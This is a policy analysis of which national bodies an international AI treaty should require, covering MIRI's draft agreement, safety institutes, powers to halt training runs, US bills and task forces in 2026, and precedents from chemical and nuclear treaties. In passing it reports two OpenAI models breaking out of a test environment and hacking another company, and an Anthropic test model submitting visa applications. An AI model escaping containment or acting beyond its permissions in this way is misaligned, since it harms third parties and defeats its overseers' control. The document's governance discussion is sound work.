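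Scholefield and colleagues do not expressly require every Party to have an institute either. They wrote in 2025 that China had no official one, although five Chinese organisations performed similar functions between them. They also wrote that the treaty would not be effective without both China and the United States. A finished text would therefore have to require China to choose one organisation or allow it to divide the role among several. They mention a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries without the expertise.

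An institute could not carry out the whole treaty by itself, and a government with only a team of testers would lack most of the people it needed. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use to an unspecified "designated authority". Accredited private firms would audit developers' security and management. States would use customs and financial records to track chip shipments, and would accept inspections.

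### A domestic agency to police research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wrote the clearest duty to set up a national body in an agreement they published in November 2025. A conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), appeared under the same title the following July.

The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to do so safely. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these could let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding the compute limit.

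Article IX of the agreement requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency. The agency must stay in touch with researchers whose work comes close to the restricted areas and explain the limits to them. It penalises people and organisations that break the rules, and the government must pass any laws this requires. The agency also runs a secure system for reporting and containing restricted discoveries made by accident, and shares those reports with the international body.

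The words "or empowers" let a government use an office it already has. Scher and colleagues cite the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintain relationships with researchers who might produce nuclear secrets. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A modest-sized agency could probably keep track of the company staff.

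But these methods depend on people doing the research, and Britain's institute has warned that AI companies already use AI to build their next models. The agency will learn less from interviews and employment records if AI agents in a data centre do much of the restricted work. It would then need to know what the chips were doing. Article VII provides for checks on chip use, but the international body coordinates them, and Article IX does not give the domestic agency the results.

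Other articles create at least as much work and address it simply to "each Party". Some of it has to happen very quickly.

| What the state must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update its register of these clusters | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | At least 14 days |
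| Let inspectors into a suspected site | 24 hours |
| Acknowledge another Party's concern about compliance | 36 hours |
| Provide an explanation | 5 days |

A foreign government with a concern would have no named office to send it to. The agreement also does not specify who would deliver an order to the company and enforce it if the international body paused a training run, as Article IV allows.

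MIRI's *Summary* compares the 16-chip limit to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so officials would have to look well beyond the big AI companies to find the chips. In their notes to the agreement, Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians and sting operations against smugglers. In most countries those powers belong to several agencies, so a government would probably need a committee to coordinate them, though the agreement does not call for one. By contrast, Forethought's threshold of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is a hundred thousand times the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins, and would probably affect only a few companies.

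The agreement gives national safety institutes no role. Under Article XIII, the international body tests new models itself and may give the Parties a summary of the results. A government that closed its own institute after joining would depend on a summary that the international body has no duty to provide.

### Two versions of the council

The international part of the plan changed a great deal between versions, which affects what a domestic agency would face. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. Its drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law" and offered the text as an illustration.

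Article III of that earlier draft gave every Party one vote in a conference that would meet at least once a year. A council of 15 would oversee the work, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the conference elected to represent the world's regions fairly. A majority of the council could approve a short-notice inspection.

The November 2025 draft agreement would create an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, test models and decide which research to restrict. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster and reflects which countries lead in AI.

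The wording on the domestic agency hardly changed, but the foreign officials it would deal with did. Under the earlier *Article IX*, staff of the international agency could interview a country's researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. In the later text, American and Chinese officials do both, though the home government may oversee the interviews. An agency in France or India might therefore have to receive officials from two rival powers and help enforce limits that its own government had no vote on.

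The United States and China would take on much more. Inspectors from both countries must normally be present and approve in writing before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP begins anywhere in the coalition. Each must also run its own verification effort, building on its intelligence agencies. Each country would need a large inspectorate, but the agreement does not name one or specify which ministry would control it.

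Short-notice inspections also need consensus under the later text, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. That country's domestic agency might then be the only body able to enter the site legally. The later text therefore depends most on the honesty of national bodies in the two countries where a violation would matter most. Satellites and whistleblowers, both of which Article X supports, would provide some check on those bodies.

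### Certifying whole countries

A treaty could also avoid the question of which body to name. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify entire countries, rather than individual firms or AI projects, for meeting international oversight standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, certified countries would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and firms would need a licence to train models above a threshold.

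A government could presumably give licensing to one regulator or divide it among several, as long as the system met the standards. It would also have a commercial reason to make the system work, because a country that lost its certificate could lose export markets. Its exporters would then press ministers to give the regulator more staff.

The scheme would be hard to enforce against the largest economies, because few governments would want to stop importing from the United States or China over an AI regulator's loss of independence. The organisation would also need criteria for judging whether a country's oversight was good enough, so negotiators would have the same argument about powers, staff and independence over the certification standards instead of the treaty. Because the scheme covers civilian AI, it leaves out systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

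### Which drafts name, empower and protect a body

The table compares the proposals that describe duties for individual states.

| Proposal | National body | Its powers | Its protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | None named | The state must be able to halt a training run, but no office receives the power | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Set the threshold, test models and make the finding that leads to a pause | None |
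| Scher and colleagues | A domestic agency for restricted research | Penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries | None for the agency; its officials can qualify as protected whistleblowers |
| Forethought | None named | None | None |

The last column is nearly empty because no proposal in the table gives the head of a national body a fixed term, guarantees its budget or prevents a minister from rewriting its findings. Article X of Scher and colleagues' proposal does give individuals some protection. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and expressly includes public officials. A government could not lawfully dismiss an inspector for telling the technical body about a secret government data centre, but it could still cut the whole agency's funding without breaking that article.

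None of the four proposals requires a national AI security official. The closest provision is in Article VIII of MIRI's agreement: "Each Party provides a representative to the CTB's Research Controls division" (the CTB is the Coalition Technical Body). This division decides which research to restrict, so the representative could be influential. The agreement does not specify how senior the representative must be or whether they take instructions from their government. They would also work at the international body, so they would be poorly placed to answer an urgent call about an incident in their own country.

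None of the four treaty texts includes a national AI security committee either, though Scher and colleagues suggest something similar in an appendix of steps that governments could take immediately. They recommend that the United States centralise its AI strategy in a body led by the White House, possibly "a U.S. government-wide steering committee". The appendix also lists an interagency group to work on tracking chips, a team drawn from across government to assess models, and AI hotlines between key people in the American and Chinese governments. These suggestions are mostly for the United States, and a state could sign the agreement without following any of them.

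Safety research bodies appear mainly in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on AI safety institutes but does not require anyone to set them up. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), a statement from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists rather than a draft treaty, calls on states to encourage such institutes. Governments went about as far in Seoul.

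### Fixing the body in the text or leaving it to each state

Government institutions for AI change too quickly for a treaty to name them safely. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, so if a 2024 treaty had used the term "AI safety institute", they would have had to explain whether the renamed bodies still counted. Countries also divide power differently between ministries, regulators and regions. Chinese specialists have warned that China would not accept frameworks defined by the United States alone, and a treaty modelled on an American office would invite that objection.

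A detailed treaty probably also takes longer to negotiate. Scher and colleagues leave many technical matters to annexes that negotiators would finalise later. They note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left out the details of inspections, which each country settled separately with the IAEA.

A subtler objection is that a duty to appoint someone is easy to fulfil badly. A government can open an office, hire a director and report that it has complied. Miotti's emergency exercises would be harder to fake, at least if foreign observers could attend. On this view, a treaty should state what a country must be able to do and let the country decide who does it.

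The strongest reason for a treaty to specify some domestic arrangements is time. A state that has 24 hours to admit inspectors must already know which ministry is responsible. The responsible official also needs legal powers before the emergency, and those usually require legislation. Article IX of MIRI's agreement obliges governments to pass the laws that their research agency needs, but the agreement has no similar provision for the people who would have to find the chips.

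Naming a body in the treaty also makes it harder to abolish quietly. If the treaty requires an agency with certain tasks, other Parties can object when a new government closes it, whereas a government required only to take "appropriate measures" can claim that it now uses different ones.

A defined mandate could also protect citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, such as the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrowing the authority that officials receive. A treaty that lists the agency's tasks can also list what the agency may not do. If the treaty leaves the mandate entirely to the state, a government can use it as an excuse for much broader surveillance.

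The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to have a national body but doesn't dictate its form. Each Party must "designate or establish a National Authority" as its contact for other Parties and the international organisation, and must notify the organisation of its choice when the convention takes effect for it. The government chooses the ministry. Scher and colleagues borrowed the convention's short-notice inspections, dispute procedure and withdrawal wording for their draft agreement, but not this provision. Adding it would take a sentence or two and would give foreign governments a place to send complaints.

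Another option is a framework convention, which divides the requirements between a main text and later, more detailed agreements called protocols. One example is the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, in which Scholefield and colleagues count nine possible protocols. Staffing and technical methods could wait for a protocol, but the national body's basic legal powers are harder to postpone. In particular, the power to stop a training run belongs in the main text of any treaty that limits training, because a government without that power cannot keep the treaty's central promise.

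## Choosing the kind of body and writing its mandate

An AI agreement may need officials to have the power to stop a training run, among other things. Drafters should list all the tasks before they choose a body, because a name such as "safety institute" leads people to expect more than most institutes can do.

### Matching tasks to bodies

| Task | What it takes | Body best suited to it |
|---|---|---|
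| Receive and send messages | Someone on duty at all hours who can speak for the government | Designated official |
| Coordinate ministries | Enough rank to settle disagreements | AI security committee |
| Collect declarations from companies | Legal power to demand records, and staff to check them | National authority |
| Test models | Specialists, computing power and access to the models | AI safety institute |
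| Do safety research | Specialists with time for work that no minister has asked for | AI safety institute |
| Order a halt | Legal power over the company, and a company technically able to obey | National authority, or a minister it advises |

An agreement to exchange testing methods needs little more than a contact official and an institute, but a cap on training compute needs nearly everything in the table. Suppose one government warns another that a company is training a model above the agreed limit. The contact official receives the warning, and the national authority demands the company's records. The institute works out whether the reported compute is plausible for the model. If an intelligence agency is withholding relevant information, the committee can get it released. If the training does exceed the limit, someone has to order the company to stop.

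A treaty needs to make some office answerable for each task in the table, but it doesn't have to require four separate bodies. A small country with no frontier developer could give most of the work to one office and borrow its testers from a neighbour. Two older treaties show how to assign this responsibility.

### The National Authority for chemical weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each Party to name a National Authority, write the treaty's bans into its criminal law, and apply them to its own citizens abroad. Each Party must also tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, what laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

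For example, factories still use phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War, to make plastics, and any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must report this to its government. The National Authority checks the figures, adds them to those from other plants and sends the OPCW a declaration within 90 days of the end of the year. If the OPCW decides to inspect the plant, it gives the government at least five days' notice, and officials arrange the visit and accompany the inspectors.

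Article VII does not specify which ministry should house the authority, how many staff it needs, how independent it must be, or whether it must itself hold the power to demand records, so governments have set up their authorities differently. Britain's is in the energy ministry. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, but the Commerce Department collects declarations from companies. Australia has one office for both this convention and nuclear safeguards.

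The arrangement is weak because a government can name an authority long before it gives anyone the powers to do the job. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998, and the Commerce Department didn't issue its regulations until the end of 1999. As a result, the American industry declarations were about three years late. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't contain. An AI treaty could reduce both problems by requiring each government to have its domestic law in place before it ratifies, and to show the other Parties the text.

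### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards take nearly the opposite approach. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each state to maintain "a system of accounting for and control of" its nuclear material, but doesn't name an office to run it. The system must include measurements of what enters and leaves each area of a plant, estimates of their accuracy, regular physical inventories, and a routine for sending reports to the IAEA. States normally give the job to a nuclear regulator. EU countries share a regional system, Euratom.

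The central calculation is simple:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

A data centre could keep the same kind of account for its chips. If it starts the year with 12,000, receives 3,000 and ships out 1,000, it should have 14,000. If inspectors count 13,960, 40 are missing, which is more than the 16-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would require states to declare. At a nuclear plant, some of the gap is usually measurement error, because plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, but chips have serial numbers, so a gap of 40 needs an explanation.

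IAEA inspectors check the state's results with their own measurements. When the agency decides how often to visit, it considers how well the national system works, including how independent that system is of plant operators. A government therefore benefits from a good system because it can expect fewer inspections.

Accounting would be less useful for AI models than for chips. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not show a loss. But for a treaty's hardware provisions, negotiators could combine the two precedents by naming one accountable office, as the chemical convention does, and specifying its method, as the nuclear agreements do.

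### What today's institutes are allowed to do

The British government founded its AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, do safety research and exchange information with other governments and researchers. In the founding paper, the government said the institute was not a regulator. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models with their developers' agreement. It could immediately take on the research, testing and technical contact roles in an international agreement, but it could not collect compulsory declarations or order a halt, because a treaty does not change domestic law in Britain until Parliament legislates.

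The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and assesses foreign models for security flaws and hidden backdoors. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list does not include loss of control, the risk that worries many treaty drafters most. In May 2026, under its previous name, CAISI, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

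Other American offices do the classified work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies that would have to carry out a US-Chinese agreement, describes two arrangements. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Under an executive order of June 2026, national security agencies lead a classified process, in coordination with the centre, to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before release.

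The centre's position within the government is unsettled. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. A foreign government would have trouble knowing whose instructions the centre was following.

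The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must notify the Commission when a model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and must report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers that break these rules. But the Act excludes military and national security systems, as well as most research on models before they reach the market. A treaty that capped training itself would therefore need new EU law.

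China has no single counterpart. Foreigners most often treat the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, as its safety institute. The Asia Society analysis describes it as a network of existing institutions that does no testing itself, though several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Other bodies hold the legal power. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing system that generative AI services must pass, and requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the other agencies.

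The table shows what each could do for a treaty under existing law in late 2026.

| | Test models | Compel declarations | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | With the developer's consent | No | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | With the developer's consent | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, within the AI Act's scope | Yes, within the AI Act's scope | The Commission can restrict or withdraw models on the EU market |
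| China | Several CnAISDA members can | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services |

All four could receive a warning from abroad, although China would first have to decide which body would respond. Only the EU AI Office combines technical staff with legal power over frontier developers, and few of those developers are European. The countries that matter most to a treaty on frontier training would have to pass laws, or at least move powers between agencies, before their institutes could enforce it.

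### The dispute over the power to halt

The American government has shown that it can stop a release without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public altogether. But a trade rule aimed at foreign users is poorly suited to stopping a domestic training run. The administration has also not published its testing framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that this leaves it unclear which models are covered and whether companies may still share them with other governments. Even people who disagree about how much power the government should have would mostly want that power set out in writing.

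OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require a government evaluation before the most capable models are released to the public. The evaluator would recommend precautions but could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would decide whether to release, and would have to publish the evaluation's findings and their response. If the evaluator missed its legal deadline for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

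Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects most strongly to that deadline. The rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest, because the model ships if the office is overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. He accepts the real value of keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. But if the company disagrees with the evaluator, only disclosure and later lawsuits remain, and neither can undo a catastrophe.

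Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a framework that goes further. Anthropic (2026) writes that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and offers legislators a menu of options. An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
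- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or require it to go to court for every remedy, while allowing temporary orders in an emergency.

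The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, took the more restrictive of these options. According to Hashim (2026), in the critical commentary *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, whatever an outside evaluator had already found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm of a block to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the bill does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. After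 the backlash, Anthropic promised revisions. Its head of federal affairs specifically mentioned the wording on state laws, but only suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Several proposals would let an official act before a court reviews the decision. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.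 The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior officials in named offices halt development or recall a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would also require companies to build the technical means to shut down or slow their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This requirement matters because a legal order achieves little if nobody at the company can carry it out quickly.

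| Proposal | Who could order a halt | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; the developer decides | None |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court at its request | Four listed violations |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed dangers |
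| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Includes loss of control, evading shutdown, at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials in named offices | Present or imminent severe harm |

For a treaty, the stronger case is for letting an official act first, because a Party that has promised to stop a run within hours cannot wait for a full trial. An early expiry date on the official's order and a prompt hearing can protect the developer. The danger of abuse is real, given how the American government has treated Anthropic this year, but published criteria and review by a judge are a better response than withholding the power altogether.

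Even the strongest of these proposals would not be enough to enforce a compute cap, because each depends on the danger or behaviour of a particular model. A training run slightly above the cap would break the treaty, but it might threaten nobody in the near future, and a court applying the FRONTIER Act would then have no reason to uphold an order against it. The Act also applies only from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A treaty that limits training should therefore require each Party to make a breach of the limit sufficient legal ground for a halt, without proof that the model is dangerous. A government that adopted OpenAI's design also could not honour the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which obliges the state to pause development on an institute's finding.

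### Research and policing in one office

The argument for combining them is that few specialists can judge a frontier model, and a regulator without any would depend on the companies or on another agency. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could assess them all itself, and might do so faster and more independently than a private auditing industry, which doesn't yet exist. ARI would also start with government examiners. It wants one team to test the models and another to supervise each company's safety practices continuously, as the US Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

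The main argument for keeping research separate from enforcement is that the British and American institutes get their access by agreement. A company that lets researchers test an unfinished model may become more guarded if the same people can fine it. Researchers also need to publish and admit uncertainty, while enforcement officers need findings that will hold up in court. Khan warns that a new office that sets up several untried functions at once is likely to do some of them badly.

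Nuclear regulation suggests that one body can both do research and enforce rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and has had its own research office since Congress created it in 1974. But its inspectors have legal access to the plants, so they don't need the operators' goodwill. An AI institute that relies on voluntary access should probably not issue penalties until the law guarantees that access.

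In the meantime a government can keep the testers in an institute and give the power to halt to a minister or a national authority. The mandate then has to set out how the institute's warnings reach that minister or authority, or a warning may go no further than a research report. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a useful rule that requires a licensed private evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A treaty could put the same duty on a public institute, with a shorter deadline, and require the official who receives the finding to answer in writing.

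### How much capacity a dialogue needs

The Asia Society analysis calls the split between people who understand models and people who can give orders the "expertise-authority gap". It argues that this gap will hold back US-Chinese talks even when both leaders want them to succeed. Agreement on frontier AI would need technical evaluation, national security review, diplomacy, political approval and an assessment of the effects on industry, and neither country has an agency that brings these together. Without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow through, approval from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

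Its main evidence is the meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The channel ended with the change of American president, which the analysis attributes mainly to its reliance on diplomats and White House staff with no technical institution behind them. One case is weak support for that explanation. A new administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy might have dropped the talks whoever ran them, and the analysis accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental.

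In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose much less. They were responding to other writers, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wanted agreements to constrain both countries' AI development. Another was Paul Triolo, whose work the Asia Society analysis draws on. He wanted a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now. They suggest regular meetings where government experts compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining, so that neither side adopts a precaution only because the other does. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

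MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into trade. The Asia Society analysis instead counts the American delegation among the generalists. On either account, the delegations included the wrong people, and MacCarthy and Schonander want future ones to pair senior officials with specialists.

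The disagreement is therefore mostly about authority. Both sides need governments to have people who can evaluate a model, and those people are enough to begin an exchange of methods. For that purpose, the Brookings position is persuasive and easy to try. It is less persuasive once governments promise to warn each other about incidents, as Washington and Beijing did in September 2026. An expert who learns through such a channel that an American model is attacking Chinese hospitals can explain the problem, but someone else has to make the company switch the model off. A treaty that begins with exchanges of practice could require only a technical contact at first. When the incident channel opens, it could also require an official with the power to act.

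### Faults to avoid in the mandate

Mandates often give a body tasks without the powers to perform them. A mandate to "monitor large training runs" should also say what the body can do if a company refuses to answer its questions. Each task needs a matching power, such as the power to demand records, enter a building, test a model, or get an order from an authority that can require these things. The mandate should also cover models that a company uses only internally, because a treaty about training needs powers that apply before public release.

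Overlapping remits are harder to see, because each looks sensible on its own. In Washington, the National Cyber Director's office, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department have all sought or held part of the job of reviewing frontier models. Two pending bills could make the overlap worse. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Secretary power over many of the same emergencies. If Congress passed both unchanged, a company could challenge an order on the ground that the wrong secretary had signed it. A treaty can require each Party to name one lead office for each task and to say who decides when two offices disagree, though it can't itself divide the work among a country's ministries.

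Some mandates also require one office to both promote and regulate an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics doubted that it would put safety before growth. CAISI's mandate has a similar conflict. The centre tests models, but it is also supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. If the United States made it the national body for a treaty, other Parties would send complaints about American companies to an office whose job includes defending those companies from foreign rules. The EU AI Office has a milder conflict, since it both supports and supervises European AI development.

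Finally, a mandate can fail because nobody has defined the event that triggers it. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. American cybersecurity law has had a similar problem. In 2022 Congress required companies to report serious incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. Drafters can avoid some of this delay by putting a few plain triggers in the treaty itself, such as the theft of a model's weights or a training run above the limit, and letting the Parties add others later.

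## Deciding who sits on the body

A committee needs members with the information and rank to carry out its mandate. Suppose a foreign government warns that thieves have copied a model's weights and are running the copy on servers rented in another Party's territory. That Party's intelligence agencies can judge whether the warning is credible, and its AI safety institute can estimate what the stolen model could do. The economic ministry knows whom to call at the company that owns the servers. The foreign ministry has to reply to the government that sent the warning, and the armed forces may need to protect their own networks. If one of these bodies has no seat on the committee, the others will have to find the right person there during the emergency.

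### What each seat brings

| Seat | What it brings | What can go wrong if it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Secret information about foreign projects and thefts | Warnings stay secret when companies or other Parties need them |
| Defence | Knowledge of military AI, which the Council of Europe's convention leaves out | Every limit looks like a gift to a rival |
| Foreign affairs | Knowledge of what the treaty requires and how other governments will react | Good relations matter more than an awkward finding |
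| Economic ministry | Contacts at developers and cloud companies, and often legal power over them | The national industry gets protection |
| AI safety institute | Evidence of what models can do | Advice is technically sound but hard to carry out |
| Outside scientists | Criticism from people who don't work for the government | Members may have ties to developers |
| Legislators | Influence over laws and budgets | The people who should investigate a decision have helped to make it |

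The first five need permanent seats. The institute's director is usually far junior to the ministers, so the director needs a written right to put a finding on the agenda and to have any dissent recorded. A vote matters less. It might do harm, because the institute may later have to report that the committee's decision was wrong.

Outside scientists can be useful without attending every meeting. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of experts advises the AI Office. Its members must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can then investigate. This lets the scientists raise problems that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore.

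Legislators are better left off the committee, and the American constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office. A government can instead brief a small cross-party group of legislators, as Britain does with the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members oversee the intelligence agencies in secret. Opposition members of such a group will already know the subject if their party comes to power.

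### The American task force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Its three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks are also members, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

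The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. This gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The body had no budget or statutory authority when Trump named its leaders, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The members cannot give it either by adopting a charter, so they have to rely on the powers of their own agencies.

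They have divided the work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House. Michael will build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, breaches and other failures, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). American companies would then be reporting incidents to a system designed by a defence official, and a foreign government might wonder how much of that information it would receive.

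Clayton's position has a similar drawback. He sees secret intelligence and already coordinates agencies that guard their independence. But *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Other governments may hesitate to send details of their companies' weaknesses to the head of American intelligence.

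Ruberry's list does not include the Secretary of State, the Commerce Secretary or anyone from the government's testing centre. If the list is complete, the Commerce Secretary's absence is the most surprising, because the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews of frontier models, as Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). The State Department would have been useful in the task force's first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. None of the four leaders is an AI researcher.

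The members also disagree about what the group should do. Curi describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as having privately encouraged some oversight, while Michael and Sacks are wary of rules that might slow development. Disagreement can improve a committee's decisions, but this group has no evident way to settle it except to ask Trump or the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to whom the group reports. Clayton said the group will assess risks while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

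### The Pentagon's steering committee

The US Defense Department's steering committee on advanced AI has a firmer legal basis. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, told the department to establish it by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary leads it together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It has eleven other named seats:

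- the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, and intelligence, and the comptroller, who manages the budget
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer

The defence secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department. The committee must meet at least every three months, forecast AI development, including progress towards artificial general intelligence, and plan how humans can override the systems the military adopts. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027.

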